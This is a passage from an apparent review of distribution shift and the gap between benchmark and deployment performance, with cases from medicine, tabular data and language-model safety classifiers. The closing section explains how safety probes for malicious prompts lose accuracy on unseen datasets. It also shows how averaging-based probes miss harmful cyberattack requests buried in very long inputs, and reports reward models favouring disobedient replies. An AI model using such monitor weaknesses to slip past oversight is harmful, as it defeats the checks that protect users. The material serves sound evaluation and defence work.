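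Zhang and colleagues suggest that planted correlations are easier to handle because they usually involve one variable and a very strong link, while spurious correlations in real data are subtler and harder to isolate. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument that these methods suit simple signals that change a lot between training environments, such as the colours in Colored MNIST, but may not suit subtle signals spread over many features. Even with simple signals, the advantage can be small. On a version of Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a rule that works equally well in every training environment, beat ordinary training by 3 points with 500 training images and by 1 point with 2,000.

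Constructed tests can still show large gains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applied the same method to text classification and created a misleading shortcut in three ways in each of three datasets. When the test data reversed the shortcut, the method beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On source data, where the shortcut still worked, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower.

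Whether that is a good trade depends on how often shortcuts reverse. If a method gains $g$ points where the shortcut has reversed and loses $c$ where it still holds, and a share $q$ of future cases are of the reversed kind, then the method helps overall when

$$qg-(1-q)c>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

If the gain $g$ is 20 points where the shortcut has reversed and the loss $c$ is 5 points elsewhere, the gain offsets the loss only if the share $q$ of future cases from places where the shortcut has reversed is at least a fifth. The constructed test measures $g$ and $c$, but estimating $q$ requires evidence about real use.

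### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that tests using planted correlations often give conflicting results, which suggests that these correlations don't all cause the same kind of failure. They examined published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings, and the two sets of scores were negatively correlated across all the methods.

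Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To judge similarity, they train the same network twice, once in the ordinary way and once giving each case a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. They then compare how well the two versions predict the worst group's labels $Y_w$ from its inputs $X_w$:

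$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_w\mid X_w,\ \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y_w\mid X_w,\ \text{ordinary model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, so the shortcut is probably a main source of difficulty. Waterbirds has a $K$ of 1.32, while NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so reweighting hurt predictions for the worst group on NICO++. The difficulty of NICO++ therefore doesn't come mainly from a shortcut of this kind, and there is little reason to expect the same methods to do well on both benchmarks.

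For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend computing $K$ and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In their trial, this choice beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks on six of eight datasets, but its average advantage across the eight was only about 0.35 points. A simpler rule, which averages only over benchmarks that meet the three requirements, did about half a point better than choosing the closest benchmark. Most of that difference came from one dataset, where the closest benchmark led to a method that scored 7.7 points lower. So $K$ helps explain why benchmarks disagree, but it is not yet a dependable way to choose a method.

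Agreement between benchmarks is also weak evidence about real use, because two artificial tests can agree when they are artificial in the same way. For example, Waterbirds did well on the third requirement, but one of the benchmarks in the comparison was Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made by replacing the backgrounds with urban and rural scenes.

### Can a benchmark with a straight line reveal shortcuts?

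Many natural benchmarks have a different weakness. Miller and colleagues found that source and target accuracy usually rise together. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark with this pattern cannot test whether a model relies on spurious correlations.

In an invented example, three models are equally good apart from how much they rely on a shortcut. The shortcut is weaker in one target distribution than in the source, and reversed in another.

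| Reliance on the shortcut | Source | Target, shortcut weaker | Target, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Some | 84% | 71% | 65% |
| Heavy | 88% | 72% | 60% |

When the shortcut is weaker in the target data but not reversed, it still helps a little, so the model that relies on it most scores highest on both source and target. A benchmark built on this shift would give higher scores for the reliance it was meant to expose. Relying on the shortcut lowers the target score only when the shortcut is reversed, and in that case the model with the best source accuracy has the worst target accuracy.

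Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut. When those conditions hold, they show, the strong positive relation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on the shifted one disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still have that relation. The 2026 version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists the few benchmarks suited to testing for shortcut reliance, and recommends looking for events that disrupted old patterns, such as a pandemic.

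The pattern also depends on which models are compared. If they all rely on the shortcut equally and differ only in general ability, their scores on the two tests can rise together even when the shortcut does serious harm. A straight line therefore shows that the benchmark doesn't separate these particular models by how much they rely on the shortcut, which is a slightly weaker conclusion than that the shift is harmless.

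One reply is that the benchmarks may accurately reflect real conditions. Perhaps harmful reversals are rare, and ordinary training performs best on natural shifts because it is usually the best choice. A developer who wants good average performance would then have no reason to prefer a benchmark full of reversals.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that average accuracy can hide the harm spurious correlations do. They searched the target data of widely used benchmarks for groups of related cases in which models with higher source accuracy did worse. Some of the groups they found contained more than half of the target data. If, as source accuracy improves, target accuracy falls from 60% to 55% on one half of the target data and rises from 60% to 75% on the other, overall target accuracy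 still rises from 60% to 65%.

A search like this will sometimes find a group by luck, but a coherent group that covers half of the data is hard to explain that way. Finding such a group still doesn't refute the reply. In the invented example, a developer who cares about the average should still pick the model with the higher source accuracy, but a hospital whose patients all resemble the first half should not. Salaudeen's own claim, as quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, covers only "some critical situations" in which models need to be more robust to spurious correlations.

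### Language models tested on several shifts

Researchers often use a single shifted dataset to test how well a language model generalises. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether success on one such dataset predicts success on another. Their task was natural language inference, which here meant deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned (further trained) seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 32, 64 or 128 examples. The examples came from either SNLI, a collection based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. The researchers then tested each model on seven shifted datasets.

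The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from SNLI. Guessing scores 50%.

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI: many genres | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail: science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE: general sentences | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS: cases that defeat simple rules | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI: cases people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
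| WNLI: what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS: misleading paraphrases | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 score within 2 points of each other on the source data and on MNLI, but OPT scores 16 points higher on SciTail and OLMo2 scores 20 points higher on PAWS. A tester who had only one of those last two datasets would prefer the model that does worse on the other.

Differences between models could come from their size or general quality, so Boglioni and colleagues also looked within each model's training. At regular points $t$ they recorded its source accuracy $s_t$ and its accuracy $s_t^d$ on each shifted test $d$. They fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the second from the first, and kept what the curve failed to explain:

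$$e_t^d=s_t^d-f^d(s_t),\qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2}=\operatorname{corr}\big(e^{d_1},e^{d_2}\big).$$

The residual $e_t^d$ is much like effective robustness, but is computed for one model at different stages of training. The partial correlation $\rho$ measures whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one test also does unexpectedly well on another at the same stage of training.

In an invented example, accuracy on two tests rises as source accuracy does:

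| Source accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, predicted | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Test A, actual | 57% | 58% | 63% | 72% |
| Test B, predicted | 52% | 56% | 60% | 64% |
| Test B, actual | 51% | 57% | 61% | 63% |

The partial correlation between the two tests is −1, because whenever the model scores higher than predicted on test A, it scores lower than predicted on test B. The actual scores still have a correlation of 0.85, which on its own looks like good evidence that one predicts the other.

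In the real experiments, Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. The same two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't become consistently stronger in larger models, and neither choice of training data made them more regular. Whether one test predicts another therefore seems to depend on the model as well as on the two tests. This weakens the assumption that a relation found in old models will hold for new ones.

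The study covers only one task, because few others have so many shifted test sets. Its models have at most 32 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best current ones. Boglioni and colleagues could not determine whether the models had seen the test data in pretraining.

Noise may also explain some of the irregularity. After training on 32 examples from MNLI, OPT 30B scored between 51% and 61% on all seven shifted tests. When a model has barely learned a task, its scores change largely by chance, and correlations between chance changes can be positive or negative. The partial correlations also compare stages of one model's training, so they are more relevant to deciding when to stop training than to choosing between finished models. The large and opposite gaps on SciTail and PAWS are more direct evidence for choosing between finished models, although they come from only two models.

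## Where constructed tests and real deployments differ

In a constructed shift, the experimenter usually chooses one or two things to change. In a deployment, the people, instruments, label meanings and staff behaviour can all differ from those in the training data at once, and they keep changing after the model goes into use. Benchmarks also differ from deployment because their designers choose which shifts to include.

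### Who is in the target population

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that sorts pregnant women by risk, using their age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. Its developers trained it on public datasets from Asia, then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

| | Benchmark data | Nigerian records |
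|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| High-risk women caught, at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

An AUC of 0.865 means the model still ranks women usefully by risk, so "fail" is a little strong for a clinic that only wants to see the riskiest women first. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency, is more serious. A clinic that acts on the predicted risks would be using numbers that are off by about 23 percentage points on average.

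The model did worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUC there was 0.581 (confidence interval 0.430 to 0.732), so it may have ranked them no better than chance. In this group, it also mislabeled two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk as high-risk.

No reference model was trained on Nigerian women, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from harder cases. But on the same Nigerian records, models trained on data from the Kaggle and UCI repositories had an AUC of 0.920, while models trained on data from Mendeley, another repository, had 0.816. Choosing one convenience sample over the other therefore changed the AUC by about as much as the whole drop from benchmark to clinic.

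### How the inputs are measured

In medicine, a test on stored data often leaves out the cases that staff failed to record properly. For example, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All of the photographs were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge.

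A clinic has to deal with every patient, including those whose photographs are unclear. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work.

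In a hypothetical example, a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have the disease, and 20% of the photographs are too poor to grade. An AI system wrongly refers 5% of the healthy patients with gradable photographs, which is 36 people. If the clinic refers everyone with a poor photograph, it sends another 180 healthy people to a specialist. A test that used only gradable photographs would leave out those 180 referrals.

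A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included this problem in its design. It followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The study counted 2,412 referrals, or 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. An ordinary benchmark would measure the system's high accuracy but not the heavy load of referrals.

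### What the label means, and whose outcome is visible

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

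Part of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the University of Michigan's IHPI, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs and their timing.

A billing code records that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but not when. Suppose a model flags 40 of 100 sepsis patients before the illness begins and another 40 only afterwards. Scored against billing codes, it catches 80% of cases, although it gives a useful warning in only 40%. Scoring Epic's model this way was especially likely to mislead because the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already begun treatment.

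Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own testing at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, starting as soon as each one switched it on. At each site, the researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted. The table gives the results of this outside test.

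| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same study. Its results still varied a great deal between sites. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, where patients are sicker and sepsis more often begins late in the stay. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Thresholds also don't transfer well between sites. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than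 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

Each site had fine-tuned the model on data from its own past patients, so the study cannot show how the model would perform at a new hospital without fine-tuning.

The last row of the table qualifies the 60% figure. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

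The AUC also depends on the unit being scored. Michigan's AUC of 0.82 was calculated with each visit as one case. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each individual score predicted sepsis within four hours, the AUC fell to 0.75, and staff would have had to check 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis within that window.

The study counted sepsis only when a doctor had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. It therefore counted patients whose sepsis nobody suspected as healthy. This is the selective-labels problem again, and it affects the patients who would have benefited most from a warning.

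### How people respond to the output

A benchmark's labels stay the same whatever the model predicts. In this hospital case, the label depends partly on what doctors do, so an alert that changes their actions can also change the label.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis that doctors would have found anyway. The alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten others whose organ problems have a different cause. Those ten now meet the study's definition of sepsis, so the share of correct alerts appears to rise from 20% to 30%. Alerts can also make this share appear to fall. If they lead to early treatment that prevents organ damage in five of the 20, those five never meet the definition, and their alerts are counted as false alarms.

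Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the measured accuracy. They give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, and all four systems had already used alerts from the old version. The second reason is fairly convincing, but the first is weaker because the overall rate can stay the same while cultures and antibiotics shift from unflagged patients to flagged ones. Any such effect would also favour the new version in the comparison, since the old one was running in the background without issuing alerts.

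Running both versions silently would have avoided this. The hospitals could not do so because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

### Change over time

A test result can become outdated because the world changes or because the product does. The 2021 finding of an AUC of 0.63 was for the first version of Epic's sepsis model. It remains relevant to the more than 100 organisations that still used that version, but it is weak evidence about performance at the 731 hospitals that, by Epic's count, were using the second version in August 2025.

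Conditions can differ even within a week. Jeanselme and colleagues trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends, when staff order laboratory tests in a different pattern. Discarding information about which tests staff ordered and when made the models worse at weekends. Many developers discard this information because they think such habits change too much to rely on. A network that learned to predict the timing and choice of tests as well as the patient's survival transferred better to weekend patients.

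Groh argues in *Context Shift from Test Benchmarks to Real-World Production Performance* that developers can't deal with biased selection or change over time unless they know how the data arose. That knowledge usually comes from people who work with the data, such as a nurse who knows that the laboratory is short-staffed on Sundays.

### Dividing a drop between inputs and outcomes

The earlier example with two kinds of case divided a drop in score between changed inputs and a changed relation of outcome to input. The method of Cai and colleagues works for any mix of inputs. Let $r_S(x)$ and $r_T(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ at the source and at the target. Then

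$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)=\big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}\,r_S-\mathbb{E}_S\,r_S\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}\big[r_T-r_S\big]+\big[\mathbb{E}_T\,r_T-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}\,r_T\big].$$

The first bracket is large when hard cases found in the source are more common in the target. The middle term is the effect of a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. The last bracket is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or missing in the source.

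To estimate the terms, the analyst trains a second classifier to tell source cases from target cases. A case from either group gets a high weight if it looks as if it could have come from the other. The weighted cases represent the shared mix.

Cai and colleagues checked the method on shifts whose cause they knew, using a model that predicts who has a job. In one test, the training sample contained only people aged 25 or under, and accuracy on the general population was 66%. The method attributed most of the accuracy loss to the last bracket, which suggests collecting data on older people, and doing so raised accuracy to 73%. In another test, the training sample included older people but had too many young people. The method attributed more of the loss to the first bracket than in the first test, which suggests reweighting, and this raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

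Whether a difference between two places is concept shift or covariate shift can depend on which features are recorded. Cai and colleagues created the drop from West Virginia to Maryland, described earlier, by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland are better educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded traits had different chances of having a job in the two states. The method correctly reported a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. With education added, a new model trained only on West Virginia reached 70% in Maryland instead of 61%.

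*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces the idea of decomposing a performance drop to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists use to split a disparity between groups into a part due to their characteristics and a part due to how outcomes depend on those characteristics. Newer methods also examine subgroups. If a model's error rises by 10 points for half of the patients and falls by 10 for the rest, the average error does not change, so there is no overall drop to decompose. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore looks first for subgroups with a large decline, then for the variables that explain it. An expert has to decide beforehand how large a subgroup and its decline must be to be worth reporting.

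### Where the inputs do not overlap

The middle term compares the source and the target on the same inputs, so it can be computed only for inputs that occur in both.

Suppose a hospital that treats only adults sells its model to another hospital where half of the patients are children. The model's error rate is 10% for adults at both hospitals and 40% for children, so its overall error rate rises from 10% to 25%. The shared mix contains only adults, for whom the error rate hasn't changed, so the method attributes the entire 15-point increase to changed inputs.

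That is formally correct, but it leaves open whether $P(Y\mid X)$ differs for children. If children in the two hospitals' cities have the same illnesses, records from a children's clinic near the first hospital would repair the model. If they don't, only records from the second hospital would help. The available data can't distinguish these cases. A small overlap would make the comparison possible, but it would rest on a few heavily weighted patients.

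Convenience samples often have gaps in coverage and may leave out whole groups. Splitting such a sample into training and test sets therefore gives the least information about the people it underrepresents or omits.

### Which shifts the designers choose

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) uses this method to identify the kind of shift that occurs in real tabular data. Its 2023 benchmark, WhyShift, mostly compares places, such as one American state with another. The paper also examines well-known tests that train a model on one demographic group and test it on another. In these tests, the model does almost as well as a reference model trained on the target group, so the relation between input and outcome must be much the same in those groups.

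Shifts between places were different. The table shows seven examples. The last column gives the $R^2$ of a straight line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy, across 22 methods with many settings each.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to $P(Y\mid X)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
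| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row shows the only constructed shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues made it by drawing 80% of the source data from the younger group and reversing the proportions in the target data. It is also the only shift with no loss from a changed relation, and source accuracy predicts target accuracy better there than in any other row. A developer who tested only on samples skewed by age would conclude that the most accurate model on the source data is also the most accurate on the target data, but source accuracy barely predicted target accuracy for road accidents in Oregon.

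Among the natural shifts, 169 source-target pairs had a drop of more than 8 points. A changed relation was the main cause in most of them, though the paper gives the share as 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. The relation probably changed because of missing features, as with education in West Virginia. Images are less prone to this problem because a person who labels a photograph usually sees everything the model sees.

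These percentages don't measure how often concept shift occurs in deployments. They leave out pairs with small drops, and the 169 pairs come from only seven settings, each with a single source. Liu, Wang and colleagues also chose the targets in the table to show a wide range of changes in $P(Y\mid X)$. INCONVENIENT also selects for large drops, but it distorts the relation between input and outcome, which seems to be the right thing to distort in tabular data.

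*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025), the later version of the study, reaches the same conclusion with more data, covering eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Methods designed to withstand shift did no better than ordinary ones. For methods that train for the worst case within a range of possible shifts, the type of model and how it was tuned mattered more than the range.

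### Covariate shift as a guide to the hidden change

Unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so it would help if the difference in patients' recorded traits gave some idea of that change.

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) looked for such a link in two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Each laboratory followed the same instructions, so differences between sites came mainly from the participants and small, unintended variations in procedure.

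Reweighting for age, sex, education, income and politics did not make up for the differences. Prediction intervals that assumed covariate shift contained the other site's result less often than they should have, and sometimes less often than intervals that ignored the shift. Jin and colleagues cite similar evidence from welfare-to-work experiments, where differences in the mix of participants explained under 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

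They then put both kinds of shift on a common scale. With $L$ recorded traits, the visible shift is

$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_T[X_\ell]-\mathbb{E}_S[X_\ell]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_S(X_\ell)}},$$

which is a typical difference in means, measured in standard deviations. Let $m_S(X)$ be the average outcome at the source for people with traits $X$. When the aim is to estimate an average outcome, the hidden shift is

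$$t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_T[Y-m_S(X)]\big|}{\operatorname{sd}_S\big(Y-m_S(X)\big)}.$$

(For a treatment effect, a quantity whose average is the effect replaces $Y$.) On this scale, the hidden shift was usually smaller than the visible one. That suggests a simple interval for the target, the reweighted estimate plus or minus $t_X$ times the standard deviation in the second formula. If the estimate is 50, the standard deviation is 20 and $t_X$ is 0.15, the interval runs from 47 to 53. For most hypotheses, such intervals contained the target site's result about 95% of the time, and they were much narrower than intervals built for the worst case.

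Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small random changes make some kinds of people slightly more common and others slightly less common, in no particular direction. Recorded and unrecorded traits then shift by similar amounts, so the size of the shift in recorded traits can be used to estimate the size of the shift in unrecorded ones. Jin and colleagues limit this claim to settings like these replications. The assumption may fail if, for example, one study recruits students and the next recruits middle-aged people.

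A biased sample is usually closer to that second situation, because its selection mechanism favours a direction. In the earlier teaching hospital example, the records differ only slightly from the population in the share of patients with a cough (46% against 50%), which makes $t_X$ about 0.09. The rule works for the average infection rate, where the hidden shift is about 0.03, but only because an error of 30 points among coughing patients nearly cancels an opposite error of 33 points among the others.

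That cancellation does not help a prediction model. Suppose a model learns from these records to predict infection only in patients without a cough. When its loss replaces $Y$, the hidden shift is about 0.64, about seven times the visible shift. Similarity between the patients is therefore mildly reassuring about an average in a carefully repeated study, but offers very little reassurance about a model trained on a convenience sample.

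### Whether a local test is enough

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, conclude from failures like these that, for now, the only true evaluation for a specific deployment is a test on data from that deployment. In one of their examples, a network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap photographs from 18 American studies had an accuracy of about 97% on familiar data but as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region. Murray also warns, in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, that a model can do badly on new wildlife images while seeming very confident.

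They recommend online tools that let users try a model on their own labelled images before adopting it. This advice is good and easy to follow, and it addresses several causes of failure at once because the test includes the user's own cameras, species and labels.

However, time splits gave close estimates of accuracy on later drug compounds. Epic's figures from three sites were near the middle of the range at four others, though they were little help in predicting how widely the results would vary.

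A local test is also a sample, with a selection mechanism of its own. Someone who uploads photographs to try out a model may well pick the clear ones. Even a random choice can contain less information than it seems to, because photographs from one camera share a background and often the same few animals. If $n$ images come in groups of $m$ per camera, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's errors on two images from the same camera, the test is worth about

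$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. With 1,000 images from ten cameras and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 92. Adding more photographs from the same ten cameras would hardly help, whereas adding cameras would.

A test is also limited to the period its data come from. Photographs from June can't be used to test the model on snow, and a hospital's trial in one winter covers one flu season. A trial on past records can't detect the changes that alerts cause, because nobody had yet acted on the model's output when those records were made. A hospital can test a wider range of conditions by scoring a random sample of patients from every ward and repeating this at intervals. To learn whether the alerts help patients, it would have to go beyond testing accuracy and run a clinical trial that compares patients whose doctors see the alerts with similar patients whose doctors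 don't.

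## Language models: safety classifiers and forecasts of deployed behaviour

A company that runs a chatbot often also runs a classifier that flags harmful requests. Such requests are rare in live traffic, so developers train the classifier on a convenience sample of examples that researchers collected or invented. Before releasing a new model, the company also wants to know how often the model will misbehave with real users. This requires a test sample that resembles conversations that haven't happened yet.

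### Holding out whole datasets of prompts

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a classifier for malicious prompts on 18 combined datasets, which held about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifier was a probe, a simple model that predicts from a language model's activations, the numbers the language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. In ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test sets both include prompts from every dataset, the probe had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

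A random split is an easy test here because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can therefore get the right answer by recognising the dataset, for example by learning that anything formatted like an office email is harmless. Fomin showed that the activations contain this information by training another classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features extracted from them.

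It is less clear how much the safety classifier relied on dataset-specific shortcuts. Removing 14 features that seemed tied to particular datasets lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Signs of the dataset and signs of harm seem to overlap, which makes it hard to remove one without the other. The best of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

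Some of the datasets came with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare a classifier trained on part of a dataset with one trained on none of it.

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy, trained on part of it | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
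| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The third column is roughly the score of a reference model, although the two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts. Deepset is hard even for a classifier trained on it, while Jayavibhav is hard only without the right training data. Mosscap's 99.5% may be too high for a fair reference, because a classifier could reach it by recognising which collection a prompt came from.

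The drop in AUC may be partly an artefact of how it was computed. Fomin pooled scores from separately trained classifiers to get one AUC for all the held-out datasets, and the best threshold varied widely between classifiers. If one classifier consistently gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem, since each comes from one classifier.

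Live traffic also contains a far smaller share of malicious prompts than the benchmark, a label shift that holding out datasets does not reveal. At its default threshold, Fomin's classifier caught about 70% of malicious prompts from held-out datasets and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless ones. If 47% of prompts were malicious, as in the benchmark, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. If one prompt in a thousand were malicious, 100,000 prompts would produce about 70 correct alarms and 6,800 false ones.

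Fomin also warns that held-out datasets are an imperfect substitute for live traffic. If researchers built several of the datasets in the same way, holding out one of them understates the loss in deployment. If the datasets are unlike real traffic, the estimate could be too high or too low.

### What a reference score should leave out

Reference models have long been prone to learning a dataset's peculiarities. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, which tested reward models. These models judge which of two replies better follows an instruction, and developers use them to train chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-30B on one set of instructions and tested it on another, the target, for 69 pairs of sets. They also trained a reference model for each target on up to 650 of its cases. If correct answers in the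 target had a telltale sign, such as a phrase that appeared only in certain prompts, they trained and scored the reference model on a version of the target without that sign.

They then divided the source-trained model's accuracy by the reference model's. For example, a reward model trained on Python programming problems judged 84% of American history questions correctly, which was 87% of the reference model's accuracy.

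The reward models generalised much less well in tests for specific mistakes. In one test, the instruction mentioned that the responder would receive $100 for disobeying it, and reward models trained on ordinary instructions tended to prefer the disobedient reply. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to favour replies that resemble internet text. Across all the targets, the reward model was right 66% of the time on average, but it agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks the reply that the original language model predicts better.

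As with WILDS, Clymer and colleagues selected for difficulty, making the 15 hardest pairs into a benchmark. The best method they tried scored close to chance or below it on six of the pairs.

The benchmark was meant to forecast performance where nobody can check the answers. If a reward model trained on easy maths problems can judge hard ones, a developer might trust it a little more on problems that no human can solve. This only works if success on one shift predicts success on another, and Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern of that kind. Clymer and colleagues did find that small models' results predicted those of larger models on the same shifts. Across the 69 shifts, LLaMA-30B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with LLaMA-13B's and 0.74 with that of a 3-billion-parameter model. All of these models are now old and fairly close in size.

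### Longer inputs and unfamiliar styles

Sometimes the reason a classifier fails is simple enough to calculate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short inputs. Two common designs missed 10% and 14% of harmful requests in short inputs, but 88% and 99% in very long ones. (Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

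One of the designs averages a score over all the tokens. Suppose each token in a harmful 500-token passage scores 10 and every other token scores 0. The average is 5 in an input of 1,000 tokens but 0.005 in an input of a million, which is far below any threshold that suits short inputs.

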